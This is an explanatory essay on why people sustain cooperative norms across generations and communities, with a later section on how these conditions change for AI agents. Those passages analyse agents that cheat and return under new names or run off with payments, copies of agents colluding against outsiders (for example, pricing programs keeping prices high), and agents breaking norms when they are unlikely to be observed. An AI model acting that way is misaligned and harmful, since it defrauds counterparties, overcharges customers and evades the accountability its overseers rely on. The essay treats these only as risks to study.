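In another 20 games, everyone in the group proposed an amount, and each then took the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Voting does not make saving the pool profitable, so a selfish voter would still propose 20. Voting works partly because three people who propose 10 can overrule two who propose 20. Hauser and colleagues think it also reassures people who are willing to hold back but fear that others will take advantage of them. With voting, the share who cooperated rose to 88%.

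A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose cooperators always choose 10, everyone else chooses 20, and groups form at random.

| | Cooperators needed | Chance that the pool survives a generation |
|---|---|---|
| No vote, 68% cooperate | 5 of 5 | 15% |
| Vote, 68% cooperate | 3 of 5 | 81% |
| Vote, 88% cooperate | 3 of 5 | 99% |

On these assumptions, most of the improvement comes from restraining the minority, and reassurance accounts for the rest.

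Voting also worked when another generation was less likely or the sacrifice was larger. Lowering the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points reduced a pool's chance of survival by about 5 points. Lowering the amount a group could safely take by 10 units reduced the pool's chance of survival by about 15 points.

Voting failed when it did not bind everyone. In another treatment, three members of each group took the median of their own three proposals, while the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated long games by drawing at random from the participants' decisions. Under this partial vote, 1.5% of the pools survived 15 generations, compared with 84% under the full vote. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which bound only some countries.

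They also report that, across 128 countries, more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies. Such countries differ in many other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Voters in the experiment saved the pool for people who could do nothing for them, which shows that many people will make a modest sacrifice for strangers who come later. It does not support the idea that they do so because a later generation will repay or punish them.

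### Hanson and Callard on the last generation

In "Future Generations," an episode of their podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss why later generations matter to people. Callard begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which humanity learns that no more children will be born. Scheffler thinks most of what people do would then lose its meaning for them. In the film *Children of Men*, which has the same premise, people also turn on each other.

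Callard finds the thought of being in the last generation horrifying, and she worries about what it implies for earlier generations. Humanity will not last forever, so some generation will be the last. If its members' lives have no meaning because nobody comes after them, then the generation before them lives for the sake of people whose lives are meaningless. The same reasoning applies to every generation before that, including ours, which she says would make humanity a pyramid scheme.

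Hanson answers that cooperation can survive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the game ends at a random time, and that the same applies to generations. One generation will be the last, but neither it nor the few before it need know that.

In the pension game, if there is a 90% chance that another generation will follow and keep the rule, each young generation has an incentive to keep it too, because it gives up 1 point for an average return of 2.7. The last generation gets nothing back, but giving was still the right choice given the odds. The arrangement is not a pyramid scheme, because the food is worth 3 points to the old and only 1 to the young who give it up. If it were worth 1 point to each, the young would give up 1 point for an average return of 0.9, and only the first generation would gain.

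A random ending helps less with Callard's question, which is about value. Let *v* be the value of a generation's life. If it consists entirely of the value of the next generation's life, and there is a 90% chance of a next generation, then *v* = 0.9*v*, and the only solution is zero. If each life also has a value of 1 in its own right, then *v* = 1 + 0.9*v*, so *v* = 10. Each generation's life therefore needs some value of its own. Hanson makes a similar point about people who live only to help each other, and suggests that their lives might have value if each gave even 10% of the weight to himself. Callard accepts the comparison and concludes that altruism of that kind is a pyramid scheme too.

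Hanson's second answer is that people want to belong to a longer history. Someone stranded on a desert island can still think, draw and cook, but he despairs at never meeting another human being. Hanson thinks a generation without successors would be lonely in a similar way. He compares a civilisation of a billion people that lasts ten generations with one of a million people that lasts ten thousand generations. Both contain the same total number of lives, but he believes most people admire the second more, even though its members have far fewer people to meet.

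Callard suspects a less flattering reason. She thinks people may imagine themselves living in each civilisation and prefer the longer one because they would probably be far from its end, which lets them avoid noticing that the value of their lives rests on something that cannot support it. She allows that a shared project is different because the benefit does not go wholly to other people. Someone who takes the family on holiday, for example, enjoys it too. She objects to the idea that what people do now has value *only* if something comes later.

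Hanson thinks that idea is too extreme. He says that if colonists on Mars saw an asteroid destroy the Earth, they would be sad but carry on. He also expects a last generation to behave better than the one in the film, because people tend to cooperate more in real disasters than in disaster films. Callard replies that a flood may unite people against an outside threat, but here the disaster is only a piece of knowledge. Neither has evidence from a comparable case.

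If people do enjoy belonging to a long history, that enjoyment solves a problem the pension game leaves open. A man who gives up 1 point to plant an oak and gets 1.2 points of satisfaction from thinking about his great-grandchildren benefits even if nobody repays him. But this does not explain where the enjoyment came from. In the same conversation, Hanson traces social norms to competition between societies, in which those with useful norms survived, innovated or won wars. This account is closer to the theory of cultural group competition than to a bargain between generations.

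He also asks how far people's concern for their descendants depends on sharing values with them. A grocer whose family has kept the shop for ten generations may be tempted to disown children who prefer to write software, and some people would not accept machine minds as descendants at all. Parents in this position make their support conditional on how the young behave, which reverses the direction of the threat in the pension game.

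### The wishes of the dead

People usually carry out wills and maintain trusts, although the dead cannot reward them or complain. One explanation is a bargain like the one behind pensions, in which each generation provides for the previous one and expects the next to do the same. Suppose Ben's father asked him not to fell the family's wood. If Ben respects this, his daughter may later respect his own wishes, and he benefits during his life from being confident that she will. If he loses 1 point by leaving the wood alone and that confidence is worth 3, respecting his father's wishes must raise the chance that his daughter respects his by at least 1/3 for Ben not to lose overall.

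The bargain may also benefit everyone who comes later, because people have more reason to save and to plant trees when they know that their heirs will receive their property. A generation that confiscated all the property of the dead would gain once, but its members would then have less reason to leave anything behind.

The bargain works only if Ben's daughter sees or hears how he treated his father's wishes, and her response depends on it. If he could fell the wood without her ever finding out, he would lose nothing. The bargain therefore doesn't support the broader claim that we should respect our ancestors because our descendants will reason as we do, whether or not they know how we behaved.

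The bargain can also break down as wishes accumulate. Suppose every generation leaves one set of wishes, and respecting each set takes 1 point from every later generation. The fourth generation has three sets to respect, so it loses 3 points, as much as it gains from confidence that its successors will respect its own wishes. The fifth would lose more than it gains, so it has no reason to keep the rule unless the oldest wishes lapse. A rule that protects only the wishes of the last generation or two could survive much longer, even though each generation might prefer its own wishes to bind people forever.

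## Why does Hanson think norms are often evaded and can stop working?

If Ben could cut down his father's wood without his daughter finding out, he would not be held back by worry about how she might treat his own wishes. Most norms leave some gap between what people do and what others can see, and Hanson thinks people exploit this gap so routinely that they no longer notice. He also worries about the norms that people do obey. Societies used to lose harmful norms because the groups that held them failed, and he argues that this rarely happens now.

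### Breaking rules without noticing

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler begin with small bands of our ancestors, who acted together to punish bullies and free riders. Everyone gained from the rules against such behavior, but each person could gain more by breaking them discreetly.

The meadow example in the norms game shows how a good excuse can make breaking a norm worthwhile. Ben gains 3 points by grazing a second cow and loses 9 to each neighbour who punishes him. If each of the nineteen others has a 10% chance of seeing the cow and punishes half the offences he sees, Ben loses 8.55 points on average and should keep to one cow. But suppose he says he is looking after the cow for a sick friend, and two-thirds of those who see it believe him. His average loss falls to 2.85 points, slightly less than the 3 he gains.

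Someone who believes his own excuse has nothing to conceal, so he won't give himself away as a liar might. Simler and Hanson conclude that evolution favoured people who are unaware of their less flattering motives. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Hidden Motives* episode, Hanson explains that he means "distal" motives, the genetic or cultural pressures that shaped a behaviour. He is not accusing people of consciously lying.

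Medicine is one of the book's examples. *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes how the physicians of England's King Charles II made him swallow a toxic metal, blistered his scalp and attached pigeon droppings to his feet, while the public followed the treatment. Simler and Hanson think people use medicine partly to show that they care, so a doctor who did little might have looked indifferent. But mistaken theories of disease could also explain the treatment.

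*Our Motives*, a collection of Hanson's posts, gives another example. Executives are supposed to decide for the good of the firm, but the consultant Douglas Hubbard found that many organisations analyse risk carefully for routine decisions and hardly at all for the largest ones, such as mergers. Executives say they cannot measure the important quantities. Hubbard rejects this excuse and suspects that they are bad at mathematics. Hanson thinks they are protecting themselves, because a calculation might lead to a decision that hurts them and their allies, while a vaguer method lets them justify whatever suits them. They accept calculation for their subordinates' decisions because they gain when their subordinates are efficient.

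Hanson's explanation fits the pattern better than Hubbard's, since an executive who is bad at mathematics can hire someone who is good at it. However, mergers are also rarer than routine decisions and leave less data to learn from, which might explain the pattern too. One test would be whether executives welcome calculation for large decisions in which they have no personal stake. Without such tests, a theory of hidden motives can explain almost anything, because the people it describes cannot confirm or deny it.

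### Why people don't discuss what the rules are

Hanson's posts on "automatic norms" begin with an experiment that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000. Participants read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They wanted to punish the director almost as much for saving the boy after long thought as for quickly deciding not to save him.

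Hanson infers that people expect each other to recognise a wrong act without having to think or ask. Someone who asks colleagues whether it would be wrong to pad an expense claim reveals that he is considering it. But if nobody asks, people may never discover that they understand the rule differently.

His post *10 Implications of Automatic Norms* argues that this was safe in a small band. People who grew up together and gossiped about the same few offences had learned the rules from similar examples, so they mostly applied them the same way. In a large, mixed society, people learn from different examples and face many more kinds of situation. Each person is still sure he is innocent and regards those who disagree as stupid or wicked. The post offers no measurements, but the simulations of private reputations discussed above show how much such disagreement can damage cooperation.

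Hanson expects people who can tell which offences others will notice and punish to gain most from evading norms. He thinks competition to enter professions such as banking selects for such people. Customers assume that bankers follow the norms they would follow in a banker's place, but successful bankers may follow only the norms that somebody enforces.

### The argument about cultural drift

Besides evading good norms, which weakens them, a society can faithfully follow bad ones. Hanson has been writing about this second problem since his April 2024 essay "Beware Cultural Drift", the first entry in his list *My Culture Posts*.

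In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, posted on 4 October 2026, Hanson attributes humanity's success to cultural evolution, which needs a variety of cultures, selection among them, and an environment that does not change too fast. By his account, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures a few centuries ago, most of them facing frequent wars, epidemics and famines. They merged into a hundred or so national cultures and then into a few global ones, which are so rich and peaceful that they almost never die. The world economy took about a thousand years to double then, and now doubles every twenty years.

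A calculation shows why the death of groups matters. Suppose villages follow either a useful custom or a harmful one, and 1% of each kind switch at random each generation. The chance of failing per generation is 10% for villages with the useful custom and 20% for those with the harmful one, and the survivors resettle the empty land in proportion to their numbers. In the long run, about 93% of villages have the useful custom. If prosperity cuts the chances of failure to 0.1% and 0.2%, the harmful custom is still twice as dangerous, but only about 51% of villages end up with the useful one, because selection is now too weak to correct the random switching.

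Hanson expects only some parts of culture to decay in this way. A firm can try a new way of working and succeed or fail by it while other firms carry on as before. But one family cannot test a rule that works only if everyone follows it, and neighbours punish those who depart from shared morals. Such norms can vary only between large groups, and few separate large groups remain. He adds that modern societies treat people who change shared morals as heroes, although nobody has enough data to know which changes will help a society last.

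The simulations by Efferson and colleagues lend this some support, since competition between groups often kept cooperation from drifting away in them.

His clearest evidence is falling fertility. He says that births worldwide peaked in 2016, that the population will begin to shrink in about thirty years, and that technical innovation will then slow to a stop. The Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) double in number every twenty years, and he thinks such groups are on track to replace the main world culture. But at that rate, about 400,000 Amish would need more than fourteen doublings, or nearly three centuries, to reach today's world population of 8 billion. I don't trust any forecast that depends on a community maintaining its birth rate and retaining most of its children for that long.

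Low fertility also doesn't show that selection used to work well. The New Guinea records suggest that group extinction needs at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a useful custom. At that rate, it might just have kept up with an economy that took a thousand years to double, but it is far too slow for one that doubles every twenty years. Hanson's point about the speed of change is therefore stronger than his claim that "a few centuries ago we were fine".

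### Where people get their morals

If selection no longer corrects moral mistakes, it matters how people get their morals. In *We Must Change How We Source Morality*, Hanson says people can inherit an opinion, work it out for themselves, or defer to specialists. He thinks people mostly inherited their morals until about 1900, when they began to feel that morality should change as fast as everything else and that everyone should think for themselves. One reader replied that Socrates, Aquinas and Voltaire had thought for themselves long before that.

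*Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle* compares what ancient and modern people have counted as evidence about morality. The ancients also consulted their consciences, but they gave great weight to custom, ritual and law, and some weight to how well societies with a given morality had done. Customs had at least lasted a long time. Hanson thinks modern people treat conscience as direct evidence of what is right, although it largely reflects the culture that formed it.

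In autumn 2026 Hanson extended this into a history of moral authority. The title of his 18 September post, "From Tradition To Interiors To Prices", outlines that history, and on 12 October he published a more detailed version covering twenty sources. The "prices" are part of his proposed remedies. One remedy is to let capitalism run most areas of life. The others use speculative markets, in which people bet on which choices would help a group survive and grow.

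In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, posted on 26 October, Hanson credits the psychologist B. F. Skinner and three later writers with the idea of managing cultural evolution deliberately. He objects that none of them explained how to stop leaders from pretending to do this while serving themselves and their allies. Betting markets might make the pretence harder, but Hanson recalls that firms he approached would accept them only for small decisions. If his account of executives is right, the leaders of a society will resist them for the same reason.

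### Should anyone steer?

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz calls Hanson "our Nietzsche" and compares his conversations about AI to Nietzsche's *Genealogy of Morals*, which traced moral ideas to their origins. In Lantz's paraphrase of these earlier conversations, Hanson was much less worried about changing values. His most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. He was willing to accept descendants with very strange values, and feared that a civilisation that prevented such change would slowly decay. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most modern values.

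In his posts on drift, Hanson still trusts selection but no longer expects there to be enough of it. Lantz is more sympathetic to drift. In his game *Universal Paperclips*, the closest things to heroes are machines that drift away from the player's single goal.

Hanson complains that people fear machine minds for having different values, although their own human descendants will have different values too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that if our descendants' values would lead them to create a world we would find worthless even on reflection, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it.

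Hanson replies by asking whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they were given. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we had not interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they had not made us more like themselves. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, in which case he would welcome its abolition. But Hanson denies that reasoning caused much of the change in values, so he can't rely on this answer.

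Carlsmith does not want to fix today's values permanently, and he remains uneasy about controlling future people. In his drift posts, Hanson now favours steering too, but towards cultures that last, whereas Carlsmith cares about values that people would endorse on reflection. Hanson warns that democracy and gender equality may disappear unless people make them part of cultures that can survive.

Modern values may already be well adapted. 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* summarises Morris's theory that cultures move towards whichever form of social organisation captures the most energy, and that people then come to see it as virtuous. For example, hierarchy suited farming, and democracy suits industry. Modern morals are a success when judged by energy capture, though not by births.

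### Tradition that lags behind

A norm can also do harm when the conditions it suited no longer exist. *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (Nunn 2022) models this with people who choose once in their lives between two actions, only one of which suits the current environment. Suppose farmers must sow either early or late, gaining 14 points if they choose correctly and losing 14 if they don't. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the climate is redrawn at random, with early and late sowing equally likely to be right. A farmer can give up 5 points to find out which is right, or follow tradition by copying a random member of the previous generation.

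Those who find out always earn 9. If everyone else does so, a lone traditionalist earns 12.6 on average, because he copies somebody well informed and is misled only when the climate has changed. If everyone copies, nobody knows anything and the average is 0. The population settles where both types earn the same, which is when

share of traditionalists = (*κ* − Δ*β*) / (*κ*(1 − Δ))

Here *β* is the gain from choosing correctly, *κ* is the cost of finding out, and Δ is the chance of a new draw. The example gives 3.6/4.5, or 80%. Tradition therefore benefits those who adopt it while it is rare, but once it has spread, everyone earns 9, the same as if nobody followed it.

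When the climate does change, the farmers who investigate switch immediately, and the traditionalists follow only as they happen to copy someone who has switched. The table shows how many still sow at the wrong time:

| Generations after the change | 10% chance of a new draw (80% traditionalists) | 25% chance (40% traditionalists) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 3 | 51% | 6% |
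| 5 | 33% | 1% |
| 10 | 11% | under 0.1% |

Nunn cites David Atkin's research on Indians who move to another state and keep their old state's food preferences, even though different foods are cheap in the new one. The most affected migrants eat 7% fewer calories than they would with local tastes. Nunn also thinks many Americans still believe their country has the high social mobility it had in the nineteenth century but has since lost.

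The second column of the table is a problem for Hanson because it shows that when the environment changes faster, fewer people should follow tradition and more should think for themselves, which is what he regrets about modern morality. This is the right response in Nunn's model because people who give up 5 points to think always find the right answer. If thinking gave the right answer only 60% of the time, those who relied on it would average −2.2 points, less than they would get by tossing a coin. Hanson's case against thinking for oneself therefore depends on the claim that individuals cannot work out which basic values will serve their society. That claim is plausible for effects that take centuries to appear, but much less plausible for a custom whose victims can describe what it does to them.

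### Stable norms that do harm

Nunn's farmers can abandon a bad tradition one at a time, because the best time to sow does not depend on when the neighbours sow. With many other norms, neighbours punish anyone who stops alone. Like Boyd and Richerson's villagers, Ben may have to burn a tenth of his hay every autumn even if he knows it is a waste. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson saying he can no longer stay loyal to his culture's key norms, but if punishment sustains those norms in the same way, he will be punished for his disloyalty without changing them.

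Game theory explains why such a custom lasts once a village has it, while the drift argument is about whether anything removes villages with the custom. If the lost hay leaves families too poor to survive a famine, competition between villages may eventually end the custom, but without famines it can continue indefinitely.

The two arguments also measure harm differently. Payoffs in a game describe how well the players do, whereas Hanson mostly asks whether a culture will have successors. A norm of having one child could make parents richer and happier while their society shrinks, and a norm of having eight could make them poorer and less happy while it grows. Calling both kinds of failure "maladaptive" obscures the choice between judging a norm by how well people live and judging it by whether their culture lasts.

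A harmful norm is therefore weak evidence of drift, since punishment could have sustained an equally harmful one in a medieval village. Hanson needs to show that such norms now appear more often, or last longer, than they did when groups frequently failed. Historians could check whether harmful customs lasted longer in sheltered regions than in regions where conquest and famine were common.

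## Which conditions behind human norms change for machine agents?

The models of human norms assume many facts of human life. Ben has one face, one farm and one lifetime. He remembers who has helped him, his neighbours see much of what he does, and nobody in the village is strong enough to ignore everyone else. A machine agent, a software system that chooses and carries out actions with some independence, may differ from him in all these respects.

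Machine agents would still need norms even if they had good aims. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents with almost the same goals that each provide half of a service, which is only as good as its worse half. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 and values the overall quality as users do, but also gets 4 extra points for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9 points. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which makes it better for the other to drop to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2 points each.

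| Condition | People | Machine agents | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | One body, hard to disguise | New names and copies can be almost free | Weaker, unless names are tied to owners or deposits |
| Uncertain end | Nobody knows when they will die | No natural lifespan, but a task may have a known last step | Could go either way |
| Memory of past conduct | Partial, but lasts for years | Complete and shared, or erased after each task | Could go either way |
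| Visible actions | Neighbours see some of them | Logs can record all of them, but agents may act faster than news spreads | Stronger with shared records, weaker without |
| Cheap punishment | Scolding takes effort and invites revenge | A report takes one line of text | Stronger enforcement of any rule, good or bad |
| Rough equality of power | A few neighbours can restrain anyone | Abilities may differ enormously | Weaker if the strongest need nothing from the rest |
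| Slow copying of success | Takes seasons or generations | One update changes every copy | Less stable, for better or worse |

### Disposable identities

Suppose Ann exchanges favours with an agent, with *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and a 0.9 chance of another meeting after each round. She helps newcomers and refuses anyone she recognises as a cheat. An agent that has cheated her can return under a new name, which fools her with probability *s* at each meeting. Cheating has consequences only if they meet again *and* she recognises the agent, so the effective *w* is 0.9(1 − *s*). Once *s* is above 63%, the effective *w* is below *c*/*b* and cheating earns more:

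| Chance that a new name fools Ann | Effective *w* | Honest agent's total | Total for an agent that always cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 20 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 20 | 16.5 |
| 63% | 0.33 | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 0.27 | 20 | 21.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 30 |

In the last row they still meet ten times on average, but to Ann every meeting looks like the first.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied the same problem among internet users who can change their names for free. One solution is for everyone to stop cooperating permanently after a single defection. Changing names then doesn't help a cheat, but one mistake or one malicious player ends all cooperation. A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first. If Ann takes a newcomer's help in the first round and gives none, an agent that cheats and returns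 under a new name saves 1 point but loses 2.7 on average, so cheating is no longer worthwhile.

These dues apply to honest newcomers too. Each newcomer loses 3 points while Ann saves only 1, so their combined score falls by 2. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than this as long as players can freely take new names.

Charging for names avoids the waste. In Ann's case, a fee of just over 1.1 points would be enough, but fees also keep out people who have little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick also propose a certificate that gives each person one permanent, anonymous name per community. For machine agents, the certificate would have to go to the person or firm that controls them, because an owner can run a thousand copies of a program and claim a name for each.

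*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) discusses ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain with public registries of AI agents' identities and reputations. Anyone can create a new identity under this standard, so an agent's public history does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for what the agent did.

In their model, a good reputation also attracts larger jobs, which give the agent more to steal. Suppose honest work is worth 20 points to an agent from now on, and starting again under a new name is worth 12. The agent gains by running off with any payment above 8 points, though it may need an excellent record before anyone trusts it with that much. If the payment is 10 points, the threat of losing a deposit of just over 2 points would deter it from cheating. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive.

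### Endings, memory and the speed of news

Software doesn't age, so an agent might never face a last round. But if a user hires it for exactly ten exchanges, cooperation can unravel as it did before Ann emigrated, and the agent may be better than people at reasoning backwards from the last exchange. Whoever sets the task can avoid this by ending it at a random point. Random endings don't help with decisions that come only once, such as Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of nuclear war.

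Memory also depends on design. In his slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer considers a self-driving car that protects its owner's privacy by erasing its data when the owner sells it. An agent that starts every task with a blank record cannot even play tit-for-tat. But if all copies of an agent share a record, someone who cheats one copy cannot start afresh with the next.

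A complete log deters cheating only if others read it in time. If a cheat keeps receiving help until news of its first offence arrives, then with *w* = 0.9 it earns 19.5 points in total when the news takes ten rounds and 20.6 when it takes eleven. An honest agent earns 20, so a delay of eleven rounds makes cheating worthwhile for everyone.

Conitzer and Oesterheld report a similar jump in simulations of a social network where news of a defection passes from neighbour to neighbour. As conditions changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from everyone to no one. Software can spread a warning in a fraction of a second, but it can also complete eleven deals before a person reads the first complaint.

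### Punishment by report

Axelrod's farmers lost 2 points whenever they punished someone. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that takes much less from the punisher: agents can report each other for violating norms, and a report may get the offender banned. Every agent's instructions include a responsibility to report violations. If a report takes only a line of text, an agent saves almost nothing by leaving the job to others, so second-order free riding largely disappears.

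False reports are as easy to make as true ones. The students in Athens who punished generous contributors had to pay to do so, and free reports would remove even that restraint. A ban has little effect on an agent that can return under a new name, so this kind of punishment works only where new identities are hard to get. It also doesn't deter an agent powerful enough to do without the others.

### Copies that act alike

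Two copies of the same model, given the same choice, will often choose the same way. Suppose they play one round of the donation game, where helping costs 1 point and gives the other player 3, and they have a 90% chance of making the same choice. A copy that helps can expect 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 points, and one that refuses can expect 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. With these payoffs, helping has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a match is above two-thirds.

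Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to help. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would give it reason to expect the best outcome, so each copy should help. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its act. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, so each should refuse, as in any prisoner's dilemma. People rarely face this problem, but Conitzer and Oesterheld think software may, for example when two people negotiate through the same assistant.

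Selection can favour helping without settling the dispute. If developers keep the models that earn the most, helping can spread among models that often meet their own copies, as it did among the sorted cooperators in the first section.

Copies of a program may have reason to cooperate with each other, but that gives them no reason to help anyone else. The 60 programs from Southampton recognised each other and cooperated at the expense of the other entrants. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note that most models of mixed populations treat artificial agents as independent, although agents that belong to one company may act together. Cooperation among agents may harm outsiders. For example, if sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high together, customers pay more.

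### Programs that read each other

Ben cannot look into Ann's mind before deciding whether to help, but a program can sometimes read another program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this case in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium", and a few others had described the basic idea earlier. Ann and Ben each write a program to play a single round for them, and each program receives the text of the other before it chooses. Both submit this one:

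*If the other program's text is identical to mine, help. Otherwise, refuse.*

The two programs help each other, and Ann and Ben get 2 points each. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program refuses and she gets 0 at best. Neither can gain by changing programs, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which both cooperate even though they won't meet again.

It is also fragile, because one extra space in Ann's program would end cooperation, and two firms are unlikely to write identical agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program, which helps 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every level has a 1% chance of simply helping. The chain therefore ends after about a hundred levels on average, and the help is copied back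 up through each level.

This program's partner does not have to be identical to it. If Ann's program helps with probability *p*, Ben's helps with probability 0.01 + 0.99*p*, so Ann earns 0.03 + 1.97*p* on average. She earns the most when her program always helps.

Agents can also bind themselves gradually. In a scheme Conitzer presents, two players take turns adding the line "With probability 40%, cooperate" to their programs. Each program runs its lines in order until one makes it cooperate. If Ann has added her first line and Ben refuses to add his, her program cooperates only 40% of the time. He then gets at most 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, compared with almost 2 if both keep adding lines.

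All these methods assume that the text an agent shows is the program that will actually run. Someone would have to verify this, which may be as hard as enforcing a promise. Reading the program may also not be enough, because a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret as a rule for helping. Mutual refusal remains an equilibrium, since Ann gains nothing by changing her program if Ben's always refuses. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that the theory identifies which programs Ann and Ben should submit but does not explain how an agent could work out such a strategy.

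### Training instead of selection

In the evolutionary models, the habit of returning favours spreads because people who have it earn more. A language model instead acquires habits as developers train it to predict text, most of it written by people, and then adjust it towards answers that raters prefer. People write a great deal about gratitude, promises and revenge, so a model could learn to return favours without ever having gained anything by it.

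A habit learned this way might persist where reciprocity would fail, such as in a single anonymous exchange, but the agent's own payoffs don't maintain it. If a developer later trains the agent only to maximise its earnings in single exchanges, the habit is likely to disappear, because refusing earns 1 point more each time. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that typical learning methods that optimise only the learner's payoff would lead the two service providers to a quality of 0.

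Machine agents still undergo selection, because people choose which models to keep. Han and colleagues propose studying training with human feedback as a form of cultural selection. A model then succeeds by pleasing the people who rate or buy it, who may not be the people it deals with. A shopper might prefer an agent that breaks its promises to sellers if this saves her money.

Evolutionary stability also offers less protection when many agents can be updated at once, because it guarantees resistance only to *small* invasions. Suppose *w* is 0.5, so that reciprocators need more than half the population to do better than defectors. If one company runs 60% of the agents and turns them all into defectors overnight, the remaining reciprocators decline. The company could also establish reciprocity overnight in a population of defectors, without waiting for reciprocators to cluster by chance.

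### Hadfield's proposal

The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks machine agents need to learn norms much as human newcomers do. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define "normative competence" as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour led to them, and adjust future actions. In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield says a person placed in any human community could figure out its rules by watching, and that AI should be able to do the same.

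She contrasts this with constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles. An agent learns little from a phrase such as "due process" without courts to settle what it means in a particular case, and norms change after developers write the list. She also emphasises "silly rules", such as dress codes, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. An agent cannot deduce these rules from general principles, so it has to learn them by observing what people punish.

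Hadfield and her co-authors want agents to take part in punishment too. If a supplier ignores a court order to pay a debt, human traders might refuse to deal with him, which gives him a reason to pay. He loses that reason if those traders are replaced by machines that deal with him regardless of the order. The essay therefore proposes registries of agents' records and new, democratically controlled institutions that agents could ask whether an action is acceptable.

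Current models have only part of the ability she describes. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test that Hadfield helped develop, places agents in simulated cafés and shops with hidden, arbitrary rules, such as which door to use, and marks anyone who breaks a rule with a red cross. After 200 steps of practice, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44%, but in 91% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering rules, not following them. The best human results for each rule averaged 88%, but this is not a good measure of how a typical person would perform.

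The models learned mostly from their own punishments. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but dropped this belief only after being punished itself. People in the test reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own punishments.

Models also have trouble telling rules from habits. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) describes experiments in which a newcomer had to follow a hidden rule about how to write its messages before other agents would share their reasoning. Some of those agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomer copied these along with the rule. It kept copying them even when they used up its limited space, as with a habit of writing a sonnet before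 each answer. Children in similar studies copy useless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. In the village, such an agent might learn the rule of grazing one cow but also copy Ben's habit of wearing a hat.

Better training may fix these failures, but it would not answer the objection that a competent agent may still behave badly. A perfect player of Axelrod's norms game would defect whenever the chance of being seen was low enough. An agent that is better at predicting punishment can more easily find offences that nobody will punish, a skill that Hanson thinks successful bankers have.

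The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts this and also asks for "normative compliance", meaning that agents follow the community's rules even when they would probably get away with breaking them. Its proposed measure counts every punishable action beyond what a rule-following agent would commit, whether or not anyone noticed it. Researchers can count unseen offences in a simulation, but doing so in a real market is much harder. The proposal therefore still needs a way to give agents a motive to comply, which is the problem constitutional AI and similar methods try to solve.

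A community may also punish the wrong things. An agent that learned its norms from Boyd and Richerson's villagers would burn a tenth of its hay every autumn and punish anyone who refused. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), normative competence goes beyond surface compliance and depends on whether people could justify a rule to each other. Its example is a moderator that enforces a ban on slurs even when members of a minority use one they have reclaimed. Hadfield would leave such cases to democratic institutions, but an agent that trades across borders answers to several communities, which may punish opposite behaviors.

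Fixed principles have an advantage here, since an agent trained never to destroy food would refuse to burn the hay whatever the villagers did to it. But it would be slow to learn which door to use. Hadfield's case is strongest for conventions like which door to use, where deferring to local custom does no harm, and weakest for customs that hurt people.

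## Do language models keep cooperative norms in repeated play?

A language model that returns favours in a game may be responding to the payoffs, repeating what it has read about tit-for-tat, or following a hint in its prompt. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by counting cooperative moves alone, but the explanations predict different behaviour when the payoffs, the game or the wording changes.

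### Strategies handed down over ten generations

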